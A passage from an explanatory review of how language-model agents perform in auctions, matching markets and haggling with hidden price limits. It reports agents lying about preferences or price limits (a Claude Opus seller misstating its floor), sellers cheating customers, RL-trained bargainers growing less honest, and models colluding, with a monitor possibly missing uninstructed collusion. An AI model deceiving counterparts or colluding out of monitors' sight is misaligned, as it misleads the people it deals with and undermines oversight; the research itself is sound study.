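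With the clock, the average errors of the models Zhu and colleagues tested fell to between $0.10 and $1.20, and Gemma's fell from $5.30 to $0.30. The bidders didn't learn when others dropped out, so the clock gave them no extra information. But it requires more decisions, since with steps of $0.50, a bidder who values the item at $49 may have to answer nearly a hundred times instead of once.

Explaining the possible results of each choice also helped, roughly halving the models' errors. In a school-choice task, explaining that a rejection only sends the application to the next school on the list cut the average error in the rankings from 4.2% to 0.2%. Asking models to plan through the rounds or think about their opponents' beliefs made them do worse overall. In the auctions, the explanations that improved bids didn't improve the models' stated plans correspondingly, so an operator has to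 test a model's bids as well as its stated plans.

### When the best bid has to be calculated

In a pay-your-bid auction, the best bid depends on what rivals are likely to bid. In the example with a value of 90, the best bid is 45, which yields an average gain of 20.25.

*Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) tested small reasoning models on this kind of decision. Each model chose from a menu of bids for which the researchers could calculate the best choice exactly. With eBay data and a fixed reasoning budget of 768 tokens, wrong choices lost 7–17% of the surplus that the best bids would have earned. Most of the loss came after a model had written down the value of the best option. Models often passed over that option even when their own figures ranked it first, and their mistakes tended towards the highest bid on the menu. A principal could avoid much of this loss by letting the model call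 a calculator and submitting the calculator's answer.

Shah and colleagues found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash made larger errors in pay-your-bid auctions than in second-price ones, as people do. When the item had the same unknown value for every bidder, all five models they tested suffered more from the winner's curse under pay-your-bid rules.

### Four matching rules

Many markets match participants without setting prices, as when students apply to schools. Suppose three agents, J, K and L, each need one of three computing clusters, and each cluster has its own priority order for the agents.

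| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent J wants | South | North | East |
| Agent K wants | North | South | East |
| Agent L wants | North | South | East |
| North's priority | J | L | K |
| South's priority | K | J | L |

East's priorities don't matter here. A matching is stable if no agent and cluster would both rather have each other than what they got. Four rules work as follows:

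- **Deferred acceptance.** Agents apply in order of preference, and each cluster provisionally keeps its best applicant. North keeps L and rejects K, who displaces J at South. J then displaces L at North, and L ends up at East. J gets North and K gets South. This is stable, but J and K would both like to swap.
- **Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance.** L's temporary place at North set off the chain of rejections without helping L. This rule removes North from L's list and starts again. J gets South, K gets North and L still gets East. The result is efficient for the agents but not stable, because L has priority over K at North.
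- **Top trading cycles.** Each agent points to its favourite cluster, and each cluster points to the agent with the highest priority. J points to South, South to K, K to North and North to J, so J and K trade priorities and both get their favourites.
- **Boston mechanism.** Each cluster accepts its best applicant permanently in every round. J gets South and L gets North at once, which leaves K with East. If K had falsely ranked South first, it would have got South.

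Deferred acceptance and top trading cycles are truthful for the applicants. The Boston mechanism isn't, and the efficiency-adjusted rule sometimes rewards a lie.

### Models in matching markets

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, University of Tokyo, 2026) compares free negotiation with these four rules and random serial dictatorship. Five agents applied to five others, under five sets of preferences and in three scenarios: a job market, high-school admissions and nursery places. The researchers ran 100 trials of each combination with GPT-5.2 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They tested two forms of negotiation, one in which the software paired agents at random in each round and one in which applicants chose whom to contact.

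The table shows stable and efficient outcomes as percentages of the 100 trials in each setting. Efficiency counts only the applicants' preferences. The honesty figures for the first two rules come from the two sets of preferences that would let an applicant gain by lying under the efficiency-adjusted rule.

| Rule | Honest lists, models | Honest lists, people | Stable outcomes | Efficient outcomes |
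|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | 95% | About 55% | At least 86% | Not guaranteed |
| Efficiency-adjusted | 87% | About 70% | Not guaranteed | Mostly 60–100% |
| Top trading cycles | Mostly 70–90% with Gemini | 56–96% | Not guaranteed | Mostly 80–100%, but under 50% in some job markets |
| Random serial dictatorship | 99–100% | 40–60% | Not guaranteed | At least 99% |
| Boston | Far lower than the others | Widespread lying | Not guaranteed | Lower than the two rules above it that trade or adjust |
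| Negotiation, random pairs | – | – | At most 60% | At most 46% |
| Negotiation, chosen partners | – | – | Mostly under 70% | Mostly under 70% |

The models were more honest than people under deferred acceptance. They were also more honest under deferred acceptance than under the efficiency-adjusted rule, which was not true of people. Hoshino and colleagues used the same instructions as the human experiment for these two rules, but different ones for random serial dictatorship, so that comparison is less exact.

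Lying under the Boston mechanism was usually sensible, and agents that did so often got a better partner than they would have if everyone had been honest. Under the efficiency-adjusted rule, few liars gained and many did worse. For two of the preference sets, each of the first three rules would have been efficient if all agents had been honest, but deferred acceptance did best in practice because more agents lied under the other two.

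Models weren't always more honest under truthful mechanisms. Top trading cycles is truthful and the efficiency-adjusted rule isn't, yet Gemini was generally more honest under the efficiency-adjusted rule. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. The wording of the scenario also mattered. Outcomes were efficient about 7 percentage points less often in the job-market scenario than in the other two, although the underlying problems were identical.

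All preferences and priorities were public. Hoshino and colleagues chose this as the hardest test, because an agent can find a profitable lie most easily when it knows what everyone wants. Their measure of honesty is also strict, because it counts any change to a preference list as a lie, even a harmless one. In the example with three clusters, L could apply to East first under deferred acceptance and still get East, while J and K would both get their favourites.

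Other details also call for caution. GPT-5.2 ran with extended reasoning switched off. Agents sometimes named the mechanism or its best strategy without being told either, so they may have recognised famous rules from their training data and might do worse with a new one. The paper's appendix prints the efficiency-adjusted rules as the instructions for deferred acceptance. This may be a printing error, because the models behaved differently in the two conditions. If the agents did receive that text, the result for deferred acceptance would be hard to interpret.

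Free negotiation in which applicants chose their partners produced stable outcomes in 99–100% of trials in three settings. But when Albayaydh and Zhao asked three agents with private costs to divide five tasks, only one of 24 trials ended in agreement. The agents had to accept exactly the same assignment within six rounds, and a programming mistake gave the supposedly free discussions the same strict message format as the structured ones. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the agents had an incentive to lie.

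### Bidding rings

Honest bidding doesn't protect a seller from side deals. In the first section's example, with values of 10, 7 and 4, A pays B to stay away and the price falls from 7 to 4. B has no reason to break the deal, because A still bids 10 and would outbid it. In a pay-your-bid auction, A would have to lower its bid to just above 4 to benefit, and B could then break the deal and win the block by bidding slightly more.

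Members of a ring can also lie to each other about their private values. If A offers B half of the fall in price for staying away, B gets 1.5 for a true value of 7 but could get 2.5 by claiming a value of 9. An agent that doesn't want the block at all could make the same claim. Demanding payment for staying away is easier when agents are easy to copy.

Earlier research found that language models can collude when they have an incentive or a channel for it, according to *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026). *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) placed language-model sellers and buyers in a market and found that groups of sellers running on different models were not always less prone to collude than groups running on the same model.

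An operator has several partial remedies:

- **A minimum price.** With a minimum of 6, B's withdrawal saves A only 1. But the block stands idle if nobody values it at 6 or more.
- **Hidden identities.** A can't pay B if it doesn't know who B is. However, the bidders then can't check that their rivals are real.
- **Monitoring.** *Colosseum* (2026) presents a method for auditing groups of agents, which records their messages and compares their conduct with the goal they are supposed to share. Agents instructed to collude left clearer signs in their messages than agents without such instructions. An auditor could therefore miss collusion that arises without instructions, or messages that the agents exchange elsewhere.

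### False identities

One agent can also act as a bidding ring by itself if it can enter under several names. This doesn't help it in a second-price auction for a single item, because an extra bid can only raise the price, but it can be quite profitable in a VCG auction for two items.

Suppose A bids 10 for a pair of blocks and a rival, R, values the pair at 8. If both bid honestly, A wins and pays 8. But R can pose as two bidders that each offer 8 for one block. Their bids total 16, so they win both blocks. If either false bidder were absent, A would win the pair, and the remaining bidders would get a total value of 10. When both are present, the bidders other than that one get 8, so each false bidder pays the difference of 2. R therefore pays 4 in total. The operator's revenue falls from 8 to 4, and the blocks go to the agent that values them less. If each false bidder offered 10 instead,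 R would pay nothing.

Lotteries are also vulnerable to agents that enter under several names. If A, B and C draw lots for one block and C enters under nine names, C's chance of winning rises from 33% to 82%. The wager-weighted betting rule of Lambert and colleagues avoids this problem.

Checking identities is the most direct remedy, but it requires a trusted checker, and the agents lose some privacy. It also can't stop R from recruiting two real accomplices. An entry fee makes extra names expensive, but it would have to be at least 4 per name to remove R's largest possible gain of 8. A would then stay away too, because it gains only 2 when everyone is honest.

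The operator could instead sell the blocks only as a pair. False names would then be useless, and A would win and pay 8. But selling only pairs can reduce total value when some buyers want just one block. If A faced the agents from the first section that value a single block at 7 and 4, A would win the pair and the total value would be 10, whereas selling the blocks separately to those two agents would give a total of 11.

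### An operator that breaks its own rules

The operator itself may cheat. It can invent a rival bid just below A's, as in the first section, or give a place in a matching market to a favoured agent and tell the others that they lacked priority. An agent that sees only its own result can't detect either trick.

Albayaydh and Zhao propose checks that could run on the messages between agents. Each bidder first sends a commitment, a string of characters calculated from its bid and a secret random number. The string doesn't reveal the bid, but if the bidder later changes the bid, it will no longer match the string. After bidding closes, the bidders reveal their bids, and the software checks them against the commitments and recalculates the payment.

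This doesn't stop the operator from entering under false names. It could commit to bids of 8, 9 and 9.9, wait until A reveals 10, and then reveal only the 9.9. Requiring a deposit for every commitment, and confiscating it if the bidder doesn't reveal its bid, can discourage this as long as the money doesn't go to the operator. But deposits tie up honest agents' money, and agents whose connection fails can lose theirs. Revealing the losing bids also lets everyone see what B and C were willing to pay, which could hurt them in later negotiations. In a matching market, publishing all the preference lists would let anyone recalculate the result, but it would similarly expose private information.

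The choice of auction can also limit cheating. In an ascending clock auction, a false bidder has to stay in without knowing when A will leave. If it stays past 10, the operator is left with the block, so the operator faces the same risk as if it had set a minimum price. In a pay-your-bid auction, A pays exactly what it offered, so an invented bid can't raise the price after A has bid. But A no longer has a simple best strategy and can make the kind of calculation errors that *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* measured.

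A fixed posted price removes the need for bids, so neither a ring nor an invented rival can change what A pays. But if the price is 5, both A and B will accept it, and the operator has to choose between them. If it draws lots, an agent can again gain by using extra identities.

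## Language-model agents haggling with hidden price limits

Researchers have had language models haggle with hidden reservation prices to find out how much of the available surplus the agents capture, how they split it, and whether an agent gains by lying about its limit.

### Ten goods and six rounds

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of agents bargain over ten cheap goods, such as a kilogram of rice. Each round was a double auction of the kind Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed, except that the agents also sent each other messages. If six rounds passed without a deal, both got nothing. For the rice, they drew the seller's limit uniformly between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00. An agent that didn't know the other's limit still knew the range it was drawn from.

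The five models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, and Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Each model bargained against a copy of itself 80 times under each of four information conditions. In every condition, the agents reached a deal in 97.5% to 100% of trials. The table shows how they split the surplus, with the range across the five models.

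| Who knows the other's limit | Buyer's share | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 50–56% | 43–50% |
| Only the seller | 58–70% | 28–42% |
| Only the buyer | 32–37% | 62–68% |
| Neither | 40–53% | 46–60% |

With all five models, the uninformed side got more of the surplus. Bargaining theory usually predicts that the informed side will take most of it, because that side can hold out for a price just inside the other's limit.

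Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the pull of an opening price on the final one. Anchoring could produce this result because an agent that knows the other's limit has no reason to open beyond it, while one that knows only the price range can open at the end that favors it. Suppose the seller's limit is $1.65 and the buyer's is $2.55. An informed seller opens at $2.55 and an uninformed buyer at $1.20. If they concede at the same pace, they meet at about $1.88, and the buyer gets 75% of the surplus. If both are informed (opening at $2.55 and $1.65) or neither is (opening at $3.00 and $1.20), they meet at $2.10 and split the surplus evenly. The models' results show the same pattern in a weaker form, although the experiment didn't test this explanation.

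The conflict with theory is smaller than it looks. The usual prediction comes from games in which the informed side can make a final offer or gain by waiting. When both sides name prices at the same time, as in the double auction, many outcomes are equilibria.

The ranges for the two limits also touch without overlapping, so every trade was worthwhile. A posted price of $2.10 for the rice would have given neither agent a reason to misreport its limit and would have produced a deal every time, with an average gain of 45 cents for each agent. The experiment therefore doesn't test Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which requires overlapping ranges. Its high deal rates show only that models can usually reach a deal when one is always possible.

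### Lies that did not pay

GPT-5.2 was also given both limits and rated the informed agent's honesty in each conversation from 0 (outright lies about its limit) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest). A score of 1 means the agent made misleading claims that stopped short of a lie, and 2 means it kept its limit private without misleading anyone. When only one side was informed, that side averaged between 1.01 and 1.26.

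Some agents went further and misstated their limits. In a trial where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller could accept as little as $1.32 for a loaf of bread. It told the buyer that $1.50 barely covered the flour and its time, later claimed that it couldn't go below $2.30, and sold at that price.

The judge rated credulity on a similar scale, where 2 means weighing the other side's claims critically. Uninformed agents facing an informed one averaged 2.25 to 2.69, so they leaned towards trust. They still got most of the surplus, which suggests that the informed agents' misleading claims did not work.

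Lying could still help an agent despite this result. Each model faced only its own copy, and they nearly always traded, so a model's average share over both roles had to be close to half however much it lied. To find out whether honesty reduces an agent's share, researchers would have to pair an honest agent with a dishonest one.

Dishonesty also did not guarantee high profits in simulated markets for services such as repairs, where the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), sellers with selfish instructions, or with no stated objective, often cheated nearly every time. But competition pushed prices down to between 2.7 and 4.7 units in most conditions, compared with 5.2 to 5.8 in an earlier experiment with people. In all but two conditions, customers kept more of the surplus than in the human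 markets.

### Training for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning. Its reward was its share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal, and included no term for honesty. They used two training algorithms and tested each trained agent against an untrained copy. The figures below are for cases where the trained agent knew both sides' price limits.

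Trained buyers lowered the price by about 45% of the surplus, and their honesty rating fell by about 0.35 points. Sellers trained with one algorithm raised the price by 35% of the surplus, and their honesty rating fell by 0.44 points. With the other algorithm, the price rose by 47% of the surplus and the honesty rating fell by 0.72 points. The more aggressive seller's deal rate fell by 28 percentage points, so its average payoff rose by only 18% of the surplus, compared with 31% for the milder one.

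The untrained buyer had been getting 63% of the surplus, but against the more aggressive seller it paid slightly more than its limit on average, losing money. It could have refused any deal above its limit, so the result reflects the untrained model's weakness as well as the trained model's skill.

The trained model had learned to demand more, whether buying or selling. When it played both roles, prices moved in the seller's favour and more deals failed. In one condition, the agents realised 83% of the total surplus, down from 90%.

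The honesty ratings are harder to interpret than the prices. GPT-5.2 judged a contest in which it also took part, and the paper reports no comparison with human judges. The scale also mixes truthfulness with generosity, because the top score requires an agent to act against its own interest.

The honesty ratings may reflect prices as well as words. In two sample negotiations over a bag of salt, the seller's limit is $4.52. The untrained seller opens at $5.50 and the trained one at $7.00, both with bland messages about finding a fair price. The judge gave the untrained seller 2 and the trained seller 0, the score for an outright lie. The trained pair took two rounds to agree and the paper prints only the first, so the seller may have lied in the second. Still, tougher offers could explain some of the measured fall in honesty.

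### Limits that overlap

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) studied the harder case, in which agents can't be sure that a worthwhile deal exists. They took 2,332 items from Craigslist and Amazon. For a Craigslist item advertised at $100, they treated $50 as the low market price, drew the seller's limit uniformly between $30 and $45, and drew the buyer's between $20 and $105. Across all items, trade was worthwhile about 65% of the time.

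The agents could write whatever they liked to each other, but only a separate command could make or accept a binding offer. This lets software calculate each side's gain without interpreting the conversation, which is easy to get wrong. Albayaydh and Zhao read three negotiations that their software had recorded as failures and found that two had ended in agreements worded in a way the software didn't recognise.

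Five models released in 2025 played both buyer and seller against one another and against themselves, in 15,000 negotiations. The seller posted an opening price, and the two sides then had up to ten rounds to negotiate. The models completed about 94% of the worthwhile trades. The table gives each model's average share of the surplus when it made a deal and the percentage of worthwhile trades it completed.

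| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Deals as buyer | Deals as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 77% | 98% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 73% | 97% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 58% | 94% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 50% | 94% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 58% | 86% | 95% |

OpenAI's o3 got the largest shares and completed the most deals. As a seller, it opened at about three times its limit, compared with about twice for the others, and then made larger concessions. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer but had the lowest share and the lowest deal rate. All the agents' instructions recommended aggressive opening offers, so the tournament partly measured how well each model could carry out that tactic.

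Skilled bargaining could also push a weaker model into a loss. When o3 was the buyer and no worthwhile trade existed, GPT-4.1 still sold in 11.5% of negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%, nearly always below their own limits. An external check that blocks deals beyond the principal's limit would prevent such losses, but not poor deals within the limit.

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small Qwen models in two stages. The models first imitated negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, then practised against GPT-4.1 with a reward that included their share of the surplus. Imitation taught them to hold out for better prices. The smaller model's share as a seller against GPT-4.1 rose from 33% to 61%. But the larger model now completed only 49% of worthwhile sales, down from 97%, and earned less overall despite its higher share.

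Reinforcement learning then reversed both changes. The larger model completed 99% of worthwhile sales, but its share fell back to 40%, about where it had started. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which was zero for both walking away and making a loss-making deal, so a model had no reason to prefer walking away. When no worthwhile trade existed, the smaller model sold to o3-mini 0.25% of the time after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning.

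Training for profit made agents tougher in one study and more eager to agree in the other. The opponents may explain part of the difference. An untrained Qwen model gave in to extreme demands, so making them was profitable, whereas GPT-4.1 conceded less easily. Bergemann and colleagues didn't measure honesty, so their results don't show whether the softer agents also lied less.

### Haggling compared with a fixed price

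Bergemann and colleagues compared the results with the agents' limits and the available surplus. They didn't calculate what the best mechanism would achieve, but their distributions allow a rough comparison. If a platform posted a price of $45 for the item advertised at $100, every seller would accept, and the item would sell whenever the buyer's limit was above $45. This would complete 89% of worthwhile trades but capture 98% of the surplus, because the missed trades are worth little.

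Haggling completed more trades, about 94%, but did not necessarily capture more surplus. The agents captured about 94% of the surplus if trades with large and small gains failed equally often, and more only if those with small gains failed more often. A fixed price also gives agents no reason to misreport their price limits and prevents them from trading at a loss.

The split of the surplus and the number of trades depend on who sets the price. At $45, buyers get 80% of the surplus, while sellers in the tournament averaged about 63% of it when they made a deal. A seller that could name one final price would ask for about $71. Only half of the worthwhile trades would then happen, yielding 75% of the possible surplus. Haggling probably does better than such an offer, because the seller can start high and come down for a buyer with a lower limit.

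The platform also needs to know roughly what the item is worth, and some distributions of price limits are much less favourable. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best unsubsidised mechanism always captures at least half the full surplus, but in the worst case captures only about half. A 94% deal rate may therefore be poor for one distribution and impossible for another.

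When agents bargain over several goods, a fixed rule can produce gains that they miss in conversation. Albayaydh and Zhao had two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. The first agent valued A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the second valued A at 1 and B at 2. Giving each agent its preferred good yields a total value of 400, while splitting both goods equally yields 300, or 75% of the maximum.

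| Rules | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 75% | 76% |
| Fixed message format | 76% | 84% |
| Fixed format with automatic checks | 78% | 83% |

The figures are average percentages of the maximum value, counting only trials where the agents agreed. Free conversation did about as well as splitting everything in half. With a fixed message format, all 30 trials under each condition ended in agreement, and the checks made the smaller model's results much less variable. These are small samples from two fairly weak models.

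A truthful exchange rule like those Amanatidis and colleagues describe would do better. If each agent starts with half of each good and they may swap half of one good for half of the other, honest agents always reach the full 400.

Haggling also takes time. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a buyer with private information about demand for a product negotiated a quantity and a total payment with a seller. The agents agreed in 98.9% of cases and captured 95.4% of the maximum surplus before discounting for delay. They took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the calculated equilibrium. At the experiment's discount rates, delay consumed 21% to 34% of the maximum surplus. Real agents can exchange offers in seconds, so they may lose much less. Liang and Xu treat the discounting as a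 stress test.

Fast replies can create a different problem when several sellers compete. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), customers' agents tended to accept the first proposal they received, which gave speed 10 to 30 times the advantage of quality. A platform could remove the reward for speed by holding all proposals until a deadline and then showing them together.

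### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested haggling with real belongings. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a $100 budget. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Their agents then posted listings and negotiated on Slack, without asking the employees to approve the deals. In the run whose results counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listings. The employees then met and exchanged the goods.

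Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, including the one that counted, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer.

By these estimates, a Haiku buyer facing an Opus seller would pay $5.13 more than an Opus buyer facing a Haiku seller, about a quarter of the average price of $20.05. In one case, the same seller sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. Participants also made about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. The price estimates could be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities as well as at bargaining.

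The survey doesn't establish whether participants noticed the difference. They rated each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, but deals that favoured buyers could cancel out deals that favoured sellers in these averages. Of the 28 participants who had a different model in each of the two mixed runs, 17 preferred the goods and prices that Opus had got them and 11 preferred Haiku's. With so few people, the true share that would prefer Opus could be from about 40% to 80%.

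Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. Participants who gave that instruction sold their items for about $6 more, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Controlling for asking price removed most of the $6 difference.

The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, so they had less reason to exploit one another than strangers or rival companies would. Anthropic's results also don't compare the agents with posted prices or with people haggling for themselves. A fixed price would have been hard to set for many of the listings, which included 19 ping-pong balls and a free day with a dog. An agent can only act on the private information it has, and one employee's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

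### Unequal agents

Project Deal suggests that a principal with a stronger model gets better prices, but Liang and Xu found that this depends on the opponent. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one got more of the surplus. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer against a GPT-5.2 seller, the buyer's share fell from 37.9% to 35.2%. This pattern did not hold across companies. Alibaba's strongest Qwen model kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to the strongest models of the other two companies, the worst result of any seller in those pairings.

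More capable agents were less likely to accept a loss. At least one side did so in 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models, 0.6% between mid-range models and none between the strongest. Removing conversation also changed who benefited, but it didn't necessarily make the split more equal. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, GPT-5-mini's share as a buyer against its own copy rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, while results for Google's stronger models shifted towards the seller.

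Because of these gaps, fairness depends partly on who can afford which agent. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, the buyer's average share ranged from 12%, when Gemini 2.5 Flash bought from o3, to 62%, when o3 bought from DeepSeek-V3. Both sides gained from those trades, and the weaker agent's principal might see only that the price was within the limit. A posted price gives every principal the same terms, however good their agent is. It can favour one side, as the $45 price favours buyers, but everyone can see the price and argue about it.

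Other protections need careful testing. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) describes a simulated market in which a guardrail seemed to have large benefits, but much of the effect depended on the software around the models. In control tests with scripted sellers, guardrails increased total value only when the sellers would otherwise have destroyed some of it. In other cases, they could move value from one side to the other or reduce total value.

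A principal can also try to make up for a weak agent by misreporting to it. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the prompts told both agents how patient each side was. Of the variation in the split that the researchers could attribute to their design, these figures explained 90%. The stated patience didn't have to match the principal's real patience, so a principal could gain by choosing it strategically, although the best choice depended on the role and the model.

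Principals could do the same with price limits. A rice seller who would accept $1.65 might give its agent a limit of $2.30, and a buyer who would pay $2.55 might give its agent a limit of $2.20. Two agents that respect these limits can't trade, and their principals lose 90 cents of surplus.
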